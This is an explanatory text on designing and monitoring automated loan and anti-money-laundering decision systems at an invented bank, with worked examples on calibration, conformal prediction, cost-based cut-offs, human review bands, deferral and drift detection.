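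A bank therefore usually can't keep a promise of both equal calibration and equal error rates. In lending, there is a good case for putting calibration first, since overstating a group's risk leads the bank to refuse sound loans, and understating it leads to loans that people can't repay. The bank should still report the error rates internally. If applicants who would repay are refused much more often in one group, better information about that group's applicants, such as their rent payments, could help the model distinguish them from those who will default.

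### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single probability. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to build on an existing model rather than solve the prediction problem from scratch. For a loan, the set can contain "repay", "default", both or neither.

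*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes a common version for yes-or-no outcomes, which a lender could use as follows.

1. Set aside loans with known outcomes that the model hasn't seen.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A large result means the outcome surprised the model.
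3. Find the level of surprise that about 95% of the loans don't exceed.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome that would cause no more surprise than that.

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of the sets will contain the true outcome, even if the model is badly calibrated. It does not guarantee this for defaulters alone. Suppose the invented bank applies the method to its 42,000 test loans, and no score exceeds 50%. The 39,900 loans (95%) whose actual outcomes the model gave the highest probabilities all belong to borrowers who repaid. The sets are right for those loans and wrong for all 1,443 defaulters, yet the guarantee holds.

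The bank can instead set a separate limit for each outcome, so that 95% of defaulters get a set that includes "default". It would then have to include "default" for everyone with a score above 3% and some people below it, who together make up more than a third of borrowers. Most of those sets would also include "repay". These are natural cases to send to an underwriter, but there would be far too many. The bank could send fewer by accepting a lower confidence level, since higher confidence requires larger sets (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025). The sets also discard detail, so cases with quite different evidence can receive identical sets (*Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, 2026).

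All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that nobody could tell old loans from new ones if they were shuffled together. Drift, a change over time in the applicants or in how their circumstances relate to default, breaks that assumption. If the default rate rose to 7%, the ordinary version would still miss every defaulter, so at most 93% of its sets could be right. Separate limits would still work if only the default rate rose, but they would fail if a recession caused defaults among people with steady jobs and clean records, because the new defaulters would no longer resemble the old ones. The bank could recalculate the limits with newer loans, but it would have to wait up to two years for their outcomes.

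## Setting cut-offs and choosing which cases go to a person

With calibrated probabilities, the invented bank can calculate its cut-off from what each outcome is worth. A loan with a chance of default *p* earns £600 with probability 1 − *p* and loses £6,000 with probability *p*. The bank should therefore approve it if

600(1 − *p*) > 6,000*p*, which means *p* < 600 / 6,600 ≈ 9.1%

If a good loan earns *G* and a default loses *L*, the break-even cut-off is a default probability of *G* / (*G* + *L*). The bank has to compare corrected probabilities with this cut-off, because a raw score of 9.1% corresponds to a true default probability of about 15%.

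Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that people often measure costs and benefits from different starting points. A manager might count £600 both as the gain from approving a good customer and as the loss from refusing one. This double counting raises the cut-off to 1,200 / 7,200, or 16.7%, so the bank would approve thousands of loss-making loans.

The cut-off can also depend on the size of the transaction. In Elkan's example of a card payment of *x* dollars, approving it earns 2% of *x* if it is legitimate and loses all of *x* if it is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud exceeds

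(20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*)

The cut-off works out at 23% for a $50 payment and about 3% for a $2,000 payment. A bank that uses one cut-off for all payments will block too many small ones or let through too many large ones.

### What the break-even sum leaves out

The loan calculation includes only the bank's own gains and losses. A default also harms the borrower, who may face collection charges and years of expensive credit. If the bank values that harm at £2,000, the cut-off falls to 600 / 8,600, or 7.0%. Refusing someone who would have repaid also harms them. If they pay £300 more to borrow elsewhere, including that amount raises the cut-off to 900 / 8,900, or 10.1%. The bank has to choose these values itself, and it should write them down.

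Regulators require the bank to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits. If this adds £60 to the cost of every loan, the cut-off becomes 540 / 6,600, or 8.2%.

Moving the cut-off can also change how the system treats different groups. The design review found that the bank approved women at 0.90 times the rate for men, but that ratio applies only to the cut-off the team tested. The team should recalculate it for each cut-off it considers.

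Uncertainty about the probability is harder to allow for. Suppose the true default rate of loans scored at 8% is equally likely to be 6% or 10%. The expected profit on each loan is still £72, so uncertainty alone doesn't change the break-even point. But the same error affects every such loan, so on 5,000 of them the bank would make about £1 million if the true rate were 6% and lose £300,000 if it were 10%.

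A cautious bank could lower the cut-off to 8%, giving up loans that earn about £36 each on average. If 2,000 applicants a year fall between 8% and 9.1%, this costs about £72,000 a year, and managers can decide whether the extra caution is worth it.

### The range in which review pays

The bank also needs a review band, the range of scores for which it sends cases to a person. Review is worthwhile when the errors it corrects would have cost the bank more than the errors it adds plus the £25 cost of the review.

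Suppose underwriters correct 10% of the model's wrong decisions and reverse none of the right ones. An approval counts as wrong if the borrower later defaults. The 10% is far lower than the share of planted errors that underwriters find, because many defaults follow a redundancy or an illness that nobody could have foreseen.

Below the cut-off, the model approves the loan. This is wrong with probability *p*, and correcting it saves £6,000, so review pays if

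0.10 × *p* × 6,000 > 25, which means *p* > 4.2%

Above the cut-off, the model refuses. This is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and correcting it gains £600, so review pays if

0.10 × (1 − *p*) × 600 > 25, which means *p* < 58%

The band therefore runs from about 4.2% to 58%. Now suppose underwriters also spoil 2% of the right decisions. Below the cut-off, they sometimes turn away a good customer, so review pays if

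600*p* − 0.02 × (1 − *p*) × 600 > 25, which means *p* > 37 / 612, or 6.0%

Above it, they sometimes approve someone who will default, so review pays if

60(1 − *p*) − 0.02 × *p* × 6,000 > 25, which means *p* < 35 / 180, or 19.4%

The top of the band falls much further than the bottom rises, because wrongly approving a defaulter costs the bank £6,000, while wrongly refusing a good customer costs £600. For applicants with a 40% chance of default, the average review gains the bank £36 from corrected refusals but loses £48 from mistaken approvals.

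| Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.4% to 95.8% |
| 10% | None | 4.2% to 58% |
| 10% | 2% | 6.0% to 19.4% |
| 8% | 2% | 7.5% to 13.7% |
| 5% | 2% | None |

Review is most valuable for cases at the cut-off. With the bank's figures, sending a band of cases to underwriters is worthwhile only if the share of wrong decisions they fix exceeds the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn by at least 4.6 percentage points. A bank can't tell whether it should have a review band without measuring both shares.

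The gain from a well-placed band is also modest. If underwriters correct 10% and spoil 2%, a review at the cut-off is worth about £19 after costs, and the average review in the band is worth about half that. With 15,000 applications a year in the band, the bank gains roughly £140,000 a year.

### Chow's rule

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a program decline a decision back to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for trading off errors against rejected cases, which the program passes on instead of deciding.

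*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no decisions. If every error costs 1 and sending a case to a person costs *c*, the program should answer "no" when the probability of "yes" is below *c*, answer "yes" when it is above 1 − *c*, and send the remaining cases to a person. With *c* = 0.2, a person would get the cases between 20% and 80%. The precise probability matters only near those two cut-offs, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. The invented bank should likewise check its calibration most carefully around 6%, 9.1% and 19.4%.

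Chow's band is symmetrical because it assumes both kinds of error cost the same, whereas a default costs the hypothetical bank ten times as much as a lost customer. Chow's rule also assigns the same fixed cost to every case referred to a person. If a bank set this cost at £25, as if its underwriters never made mistakes, it would get the result in the first row of the table and send almost every application to the underwriters.

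The rule also needs accurate probabilities to give the best trade-off, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. This is a reason for a bank to test the two edges of its band separately on real outcomes.

### Training a model to choose the cases

Choosing cases by score band assumes that a reviewer is equally useful for everyone with the same score. But an underwriter may learn a lot from a self-employed applicant's accounts and almost nothing new about a salaried employee. Suppose underwriters correct 20% of wrong decisions about the self-employed and 5% of those about employees, and wrongly overturn 2% of right decisions in both groups. The best band for the self-employed then runs from about 3% to 40%, and no employee's application is worth reviewing.

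Learning to defer extends this reasoning to individual cases. Developers collect past cases with the reviewer's decision and the true outcome, and use them to train a model that predicts when a person would do better than the decision model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the rule that gets the most decisions right, which is to pass a case to a person when they are more likely to be right than the decision model's most probable answer. If that model makes perfect use of its inputs, a person can do better only by knowing something the inputs leave out.

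That rule treats a £600 loss the same as a £6,000 loss. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for fraud teams that accounts for unequal costs. It predicts each analyst's chance of error, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. Earlier methods needed every analyst to have judged every case, which would be too expensive for any bank.

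Workload limits can change who should get a case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is the best at everything, earlier methods would send that analyst every case. Suppose a senior underwriter corrects 20% of wrong decisions about the self-employed and 12% of those about employees, while a junior colleague corrects 5% and 10%. If each has time for only one group, the senior should take the self-employed. With 100 wrong decisions in each group, they would correct 30 in total, compared with 17 if they swapped groups.

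A bank can also handle a shortage of reviewers by narrowing the band. If the invented bank has time only for reviews worth at least £10 after costs, its band narrows from 6.0–19.4% to 7.7–13.9%.

The evidence for learning to defer comes largely from simulated reviewers. Alves and colleagues tested their method with teams of nine synthetic fraud analysts. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset built for this research, also uses synthetic experts and covers 300 test scenarios. Simulated analysts don't get tired or change how they work when the mix of cases changes.

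The mix of cases that reviewers receive seems to affect them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up only 3% of the training data. When told to pass about 10% of all X-rays to a person, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of the rarer class. Rare cases may well need more attention, but passing on so many of them gives reviewers an unusual mix.

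The researchers next asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of both kinds classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, but this fell to 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they made up most of the images.

This is the reverse of the baggage-screening result described earlier, in which people missed rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the result may not apply to bank staff. Still, a bank can easily guard against the problem by telling underwriters what to expect. Even in the band from 6.0% to 19.4%, more than 80% of applicants would repay, and an underwriter who assumes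 that "doubtful" means an even chance will refuse far too many.

### Cases that look safe because they are unfamiliar

A band catches cases that the model scores as doubtful, but a model can also be wrong about cases it scores as clear-cut. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. An ambiguous case resembles past cases that had different outcomes, and collecting more data may not help if the recorded facts don't determine the outcome. A novel case resembles nothing in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, which many models do badly.

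A review band around the cut-off can miss data errors when the model uses gradient-boosted trees. Suppose the highest income at which any tree splits applicants is £90,000. The model then treats a caretaker whose income was mistyped as £310,000 exactly as if he earned £95,000. It might predict a 1% chance of default, which is far below the review band, so the case wouldn't go to a person even if the band were widened to start at 4%.

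The bank therefore needs a novelty check that doesn't use the score. It can measure how far each application is from the most similar training loans and refer any that is further away than 99% of past loans were. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter like this can be added to any existing model and makes it clear why a case was referred. But the filter doesn't account for where the model tends to go wrong, so the bank needs the band as well.

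A novelty check will also refer many unusual but harmless cases, and it may refer recent immigrants more often than others because few of them appear in past loans. An extra review is better for them than an unreliable score, as long as it doesn't delay their loans by weeks. The check is still needed with a model trained to defer cases to a person, because that model has also learned only from past cases.

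### Limits outside the model

Some limits should hold whatever the model's output. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper on detecting money laundering, says that effective oversight needs controls the system can't override. The bank should build these limits into the software that pays out loans or releases payments, and let only someone outside the lending team change them.

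The simplest limit is a cap on the loan amount. The approval record restricts the loan system to loans of up to £12,000, but the record itself can't block a larger payment. If the payment software rejects anything above the cap, an extra zero can't turn a £12,000 loan into a £120,000 one.

Daily limits reduce the damage from a fault that affects many cases at once. The invented bank receives about 330 applications a day and approves about 230. A limit of 350 automatic approvals would be useless, because the system could approve everyone without reaching it. A limit of 300 would stop a system that approved everyone on the first day, but only after most of that day's bad loans had gone out, so the bank might add an hourly limit. It also needs a limit on refusals, since a system that refused everyone would never reach the limit on approvals. Once the system reaches any of these limits, the remaining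 applications wait for a person.

The bank should also refer customers who show signs of being vulnerable to a person, whatever their score. The FCA defines vulnerable customers as those whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Signs include a recent bereavement, heavy gambling, or someone else apparently directing the application. A model that predicts repayment could correctly predict that a widow will repay a loan and approve it, even though the money will go to a fraudster.

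Many vulnerable customers don't tell their bank that they are vulnerable, so the rule will miss some of them. The bank can make it easier for them to say so by asking every applicant whether they need extra support. It must then treat health information with care and give the reviewer options beyond approving or refusing, such as calling the customer or waiting before paying out.

### Learning from overrides

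When an underwriter approves someone the model would have refused, the bank sees an outcome it would otherwise have missed. But the loan can skew the next model unless the data include what the underwriter learned, as with the two missed payments in the design review.

Refusals create the opposite gap, because the bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. Suppose 1,000 applicants work for struggling builders, and 200 of them would default. Underwriters refuse 100 of those 200 and no one else. Among the 900 who get loans, 100 default, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. The next model trained on these loans then underestimates the group's risk, so the underwriters' good decisions have made it less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that learning to defer can't handle this selective-labels problem, because the method needs true outcomes to judge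 the reviewers.

The bank can reduce the damage by storing the model's proposal, the underwriter's decision, the reason for any change and the information behind it. Developers should train the default model on whether borrowers repaid, and never treat an underwriter's refusal as a default.

The bank can also let the system decide 300 randomly chosen cases a year from the band without review. It can then compare their outcomes with those of reviewed cases to learn, over several years, whether underwriters prevent defaults. Each missed review would cost no more than about £19, for a total of at most £5,600 a year. This group should exclude anyone covered by a mandatory referral.

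### Testing just above and just below the line

The break-even formula doesn't work for money-laundering alerts, because nobody knows what a missed crime costs and the law requires banks to report suspicious activity. Banks therefore tune their alert thresholds by testing cases above and below them. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), describes raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the results.

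Suppose the invented bank's investigators review 300 alerts just above the cut-off and 300 just below it, without knowing which is which. They find grounds for a report in 12 of those above (4%) and 3 of those below (1%). If 10,000 alerts a year fall just below the cut-off, the bank is missing an estimated 100 reports a year. Because that estimate is based on only three cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 290.

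If the bank can't accept this, it lowers the cut-off and samples again below the new one. If investigators found almost nothing just above the cut-off, the bank could consider raising it. Even if a sample of 300 contained no suspicious cases, the true rate could still be up to 1%. The Dutch Banking Association adds that investigators often check sampled cases in less depth, for example without contacting the customer, so the results aren't fully comparable with those of a full investigation.

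FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an order from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes how U.S. Bank used staffing levels to cap the number of alerts its software produced. The bank had about 30 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee noted that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In November 2011, staff concluded that half the transactions they had sampled from below the alert cut-off over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports.

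Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review of part of the period found more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the bank had missed because it suppressed alerts, and the bank filed 1,528 late reports. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty and later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. The bank had known about the problem from its own tests, which made its decision to keep the caps much harder to defend.

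A bank should first decide how much suspicious activity it can tolerate missing, and only then consider how many alerts its investigators can handle. In a hypothetical staffing calculation in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a strict cut-off produced few enough alerts for a small team but caught only about 3.8% of the laundering.

### Closing alerts automatically

Older monitoring systems raise far too many false alarms. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which fixed rules escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. A system that combined a language model with retrieved evidence and extra checks found about 75% of the suspicious alerts with fewer false alarms. Banks are tempted by such results to let a model close the least suspicious alerts.

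Some banks already use scores to choose which alerts go to a person. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes a bank that gives every alert a second score. Staff review the high-risk alerts, while the system closes the low-risk ones and staff check a sample of them. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the system closed wrongly.

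The sample of closed alerts should include some with very low scores as well as some just below the cut-off. Otherwise the bank will find mistakes in borderline cases but miss laundering that the model scored very low. The model may give a new laundering method a low score because its training data contained no examples of it, and criminals who learn which patterns get closed can copy them.

A bank also needs to know what its success rate measures. The Dutch Banking Association suggests that banks with good labels could aim to catch, for example, 95% of the cases worth investigating. But a model that reaches this target may still miss the kinds of cases that earlier investigators missed. The association also recommends retraining the model on analysts' decisions, which will repeat those mistakes unless experienced staff recheck some of the cases.

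From July 2027, the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in certain automated decisions, including refusing a customer, ending the relationship, or changing how closely the bank checks them. It doesn't name closing an alert as one of these decisions. A European bank may therefore need a person to approve closing a customer's account, which helps protect innocent customers, but could still dismiss alerts about guilty customers without human approval.

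## Monitoring the live system

A cut-off can become wrong even if nobody changes it, because applicants, the economy and suppliers' data keep changing. The best evidence of this is whether borrowers repay, but that evidence arrives last, so the bank has to rely on weaker signs in the meantime. Many banks are poorly placed to see these signs, since only about half of the British firms surveyed in 2026 reported ongoing monitoring.

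### What to record from the first day

Some of the data that monitoring needs exist only at the moment of decision. A credit bureau updates its records constantly, so if a refused applicant complains eight months later, the bank can't ask the bureau what the model saw. The system therefore has to store the following for every application:

- the inputs as the customer and the bureau supplied them, and as the system used them after any corrections
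- the raw score and the calibrated probability
- the versions of the model, the calibration formula, the cut-offs and the policy rules
- the action, the reasons for it, and any override by an underwriter
- whether chance played a part in the decision, and with what probability
- a reference number that links the application to later repayments.

*ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a model for detecting cheque fraud, proposes a central register of model versions and a version number on every logged score, though neither was yet in place. The invented bank can test its records each week by running 100 stored applications through the recorded version. If any score differs from the one in the log, either the log is incomplete or the live model isn't the one the bank approved.

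The bank also needs stored baselines, such as the usual share of applicants in each income band and the usual approval rate. It should take them from the three months of parallel running rather than from the training data. The training data include only people who were granted loans, so comparing them with all new applicants would show a large change on the first day.

Every alarm needs an owner and a response the bank has agreed on beforehand. The Federal Reserve suggests that a monitoring plan include procedures for responding to problems. The invented bank's plan can be set out in a table.

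| Indicator | Known after | Alarm | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or implausible inputs | Minutes | 5 of the last 50 applications lack a bureau record | Data engineer on duty | Send affected applications to underwriters |
| Mix of applicants | A day or more | A shift too large for chance that would also change decisions | Model-risk team | Find the cause within five working days |
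| Approval rate | A day | Below 62% or above 78% | Head of personal lending | Check the day's inputs and any software changes |
| Early arrears | Four months | More than 118 in a month's 6,000 automatic loans | Head of personal lending | Compare with underwriters' loans; send more cases to underwriters |
| Defaults | One to two years | A score band's default rate falls outside its expected range | Model-risk team | Recalibrate or rebuild the model |

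### Faulty data and changing applicants

The fastest checks look for broken data. If the credit bureau starts reporting debts in pence instead of pounds, the typical applicant's recorded debt rises a hundredfold, and a check can detect this within a few dozen applications. Missing data can be harder to spot when software fills the gaps with zeros. Applicants whose debts are recorded as zero look safe, so the bank would approve more loans without seeing an error message.

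A data fault can look just like a real change in customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, or because the software has failed to match some users to their listening records. If people are listening less, more subscribers will leave, but if the matching has failed, the company only needs to repair its data.

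The size of a change in the data is also a poor guide to how much it harms the model. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of inputs may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one important input may do serious harm. To find the cause of a change, the bank can check when it began, whether it affects every sales channel, and whether the records of 20 applicants match the bureau's.

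### The population stability index

The usual measure of a gradual change in applicants is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into bands and compares each band's current share *P* with its baseline share *q*:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) ln(*P* / *q*)

Suppose five score bands, from safest to riskiest, each held 20% of applicants at launch and now hold 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 25%. The bands contribute 0.0144, 0.0021, 0, 0.0019 and 0.0112 to the index, which totals about 0.03.

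By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) object in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that these limits don't account for the number of applicants or bands. If nothing has changed, the index for *k* bands and *m* applicants averages roughly (*k* − 1) / *m*. For a month's 10,000 applicants in five bands, that average is 0.0004, so chance can't explain an index of 0.03. For 100 self-employed applicants in ten bands, it is 0.09, and the index will exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. If a band that used to contain people is now empty, the index is infinite.

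An index of 0.03 can also matter to the business. If the five bands have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20%, the average default rate among applicants rises from 7.0% to 8.1%. If the bank approves the three safest bands and half of the fourth, its approval rate falls from 70% to 64%.

With large samples, ordinary statistical tests detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test gives a 0.15% probability that chance would produce so large a difference. *ChequeMark* suggests a retraining alert whenever a test of this type gives a probability below 1% for an important input. At a large bank, trivial changes might keep that alert on permanently.

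du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap between the two distributions. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band, which gives 93% in the example above. But neither the overlap nor the PSI measures what has happened to defaults.

If the same kinds of people apply but a rise in living costs doubles the default rate in every band, the index stays at zero. The default rate on the invented bank's 84,000 loans a year would rise from 3.4% to 6.8%, costing it about £19 million a year. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports the same result from a test that reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans and left the inputs unchanged. None of the four indicators based on inputs and scores moved.

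The same study trained a simple model on Lending Club's 2008 loans and monitored the next ten years without updating it.

| Year | Default rate | Index for scores | Index for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.62 | 1.44 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.82 | 1.68 |

Both indices were higher in 2013, when defaults had hardly risen, than in 2017, when more than a quarter of loans defaulted. The index for inputs was above 0.25 every year, so an alarm set at that level would have been on for the whole decade. The test shows that a higher index doesn't necessarily mean a bigger problem, although a bank wouldn't normally leave a model unchanged for so long.

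### Scores and approval rates

The bank should monitor inputs as well as scores, because changes in two inputs can cancel out in the score. If applicants' incomes and debts both fall, the average score may stay the same even though the model is now scoring a different population.

Approval rates are simple to follow and show directly what the system is doing. The bank receives about 330 applications a day and approves about 70%. By chance, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

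√(0.7 × 0.3 / 330) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Three standard deviations either side of the mean runs from about 62% to 78%. The upper alarm would sound at about 257 approvals, well before the hard limit of 300. A legitimate cause, such as an advertising campaign, can also trigger the alarm, so staff should record planned campaigns where the alarm's owner can see them.

### Early arrears

A borrower who misses payments soon after taking out a loan gives the bank its first evidence about outcomes. The invented bank counts borrowers who fall at least 30 days behind within four months. The system grants about 6,000 loans a month without review, and the bank expects 1.5% of them to reach early arrears. The expected number is

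6,000 × 0.015 = 90

If borrowers fall behind independently, the standard deviation is

√(6,000 × 0.015 × 0.985) ≈ 9.4

An alarm set three standard deviations above the expected 90 cases would trigger at about 118 cases (90 + 3 × 9.4). If the arrears rate is stable, chance would trigger it only about once in 45 years.

This alarm is slow to detect a moderate problem. If the true rate rises to 1.8%, there will be an average of 108 cases a month, and the count will exceed 118 in only about 15% of months. On average, the bank would wait six or seven months for an alarm, plus the four months it takes to get results for each group of loans.

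A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, responds sooner because it adds up small excesses. The bank chooses a reference value halfway between the normal 90 and the troubling 108. Each month, it adds the excess over 99 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + cases − 99)

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 25.

| Month | Early arrears | Running total |
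|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 5 |
| 2 | 112 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 20 |
| 4 | 115 | 36 |

The chart raises an alarm in the fourth month, although no single month exceeded 118. At a true rate of 1.8%, it takes three to four months on average to raise an alarm, and it gives about as few false alarms as the simple limit. The bank can use both the chart and the simple limit, since the limit catches a sudden jump and is easier to explain.

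More complex charts track several quantities at once. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) tracks the direction in which each new outcome would push a model's parameters. It applies this method to credit-risk models trained on data from 2003 to 2005, to try to detect trouble before the crash of December 2007. The paper reports better results than competing methods in all its examples. In one simulation, its chart detected a change that did not affect the model's error rate. The method requires outcomes, however, so banks still have to wait for them.

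Early arrears can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A failed direct-debit run can push thousands of borrowers into arrears, and an earlier reminder letter can keep people out of arrears without making them safer borrowers. The bank should compare arrears on the system's loans with arrears on loans that underwriters granted in the same month. If arrears rose in both groups, the economy or the payment system is the more likely cause. If they rose only in the system's group, the bank should check the model first.

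### Waiting for defaults

The invented bank counts defaults over two years, so it makes about 240,000 decisions before the first month's loans have their full outcomes. With a 12-month definition of default, it would make about 120,000. In the meantime, it can compare each month's loans with earlier loans at the same age. If 1.2% of one month's loans have defaulted after nine months, and 0.8% of earlier loans had defaulted by that age, the bank can investigate without waiting another 15 months.

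Comparing loans of different ages can mislead. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the data left out loans that were still outstanding, so the study couldn't show how much of the rise was real.

The models in that study still ranked borrowers as well as before. The best model had an AUC of 0.659, compared with 0.652 on the 2013 loans. But their predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting the log odds of every loan by one constant cut this error to between 0.5 and 3 points. A model retrained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better. These results favour recalibration over a rebuild, although the correction used the actual 2016 default rate, which a bank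 wouldn't know until the outcomes arrived. The study might also have missed smaller changes in the relation between inputs and defaults. When the researchers introduced such changes artificially, their method responded clearly only to the largest, which altered about 9% of outcomes.

During the pandemic, the data fed into credit models worsened while repayment improved. *DriftSurf* (2020) illustrates the first effect, without measuring it. Millions of people lost jobs, had lower savings and took on more debt during lockdowns, so a model trained earlier might have rated them as much worse risks than they were. Meanwhile, arrears on American credit cards fell over the following year, helped by government payments and lenders' payment holidays. A bank would have expected a wave of defaults if it relied on its input data, or thought its customers were unusually secure if it relied on arrears.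 Neither indicator showed what would happen when the support ended, so lenders needed judgement about the economy as well as monitoring.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

A bank can use the calibrated probabilities to estimate how its loans will perform. A loan with a chance of default *p* earns £600 − £6,600*p* on average. If the average *p* on a month's 7,000 loans rises from 3.4% to 4.0%, the estimated number of defaults rises from 238 to 280, and estimated profit falls by about £277,000.

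*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) improves on this estimate with a four-step method that adjusts for changes in who applies.

1. Train a second model to distinguish recent applicants from older ones whose outcomes are known.
2. Use it to give more weight to older applicants who resemble recent ones.
3. Refit the calibration formula on the weighted older cases.
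4. Apply the new probabilities to recent applicants and calculate the expected result.

In tests on more than 900 combinations of census data and models, the method gave more accurate estimates overall than competing methods. Three of the researchers worked at NannyML, which makes monitoring software. The method's accuracy depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. If they are off by an average of 1 percentage point, the estimated default rate can also be off by 1 percentage point, and the estimated profit by up to £66 a loan.

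All this assumes that people with the same recorded facts still default at the same rate. If a rise in living costs doubles every group's default rate, the method will still predict 238 defaults. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, concludes that accurately estimating the loss of performance without outcomes requires further assumptions.

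To show what happens when the assumption is wrong, Leest and colleagues tested two kinds of estimate on the music service's model. One assumes that the customers have changed, and the other that only the recording of their data has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What really changed | Assume no change in performance | Assume customers changed | Assume recording changed |
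|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method. Modelling the two changes separately generally improved the estimates, but this requires records of faults in the data supply.

Other methods raise an alarm without estimating performance. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model to flag cases the first will get badly wrong, and raise an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises significantly. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, since it only has to separate the worst cases from the rest. The test can also be run continuously, whereas an ordinary test becomes more likely to give a false alarm with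 each check. The method's guarantee against false alarms holds if cases that the second model wrongly flags don't become more common.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much several models disagree about new cases. Both methods depend on the inputs, so neither can detect that defaults have doubled among people whose inputs look the same as before.

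A bank can sometimes pay to learn outcomes sooner. For example, it could phone 300 cardholders to ask whether they made a recent payment. This takes days, whereas disputes can take months. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) notes that a limited number of well-chosen labels (confirmed outcomes) can greatly improve an evaluation. Calls help much less with loans, because they cannot establish whether a borrower will default next year.

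### Customer groups and false alarms

The total of wrongly declined payments can stay stable while one group of customers is seriously harmed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a test of a fraud system in which a change in the data led to more wrongly declined payments for some groups and fewer for others. The total barely changed, and neither the overall decline rate nor the fraud loss triggered an alarm.

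In testing, the invented bank's system approved women at 0.90 times the rate for men. If half of a month's 10,000 applicants are women, chance typically moves this ratio by about 0.012, so a fall below 0.86 needs an explanation. Arrears in small groups take longer to judge. Among 300 loans a month to self-employed people, the bank expects 4.5 early arrears, and a limit three standard deviations above that would be about 11. The arrears rate would have to more than double before an alarm became likely, so the bank should combine several months of data.

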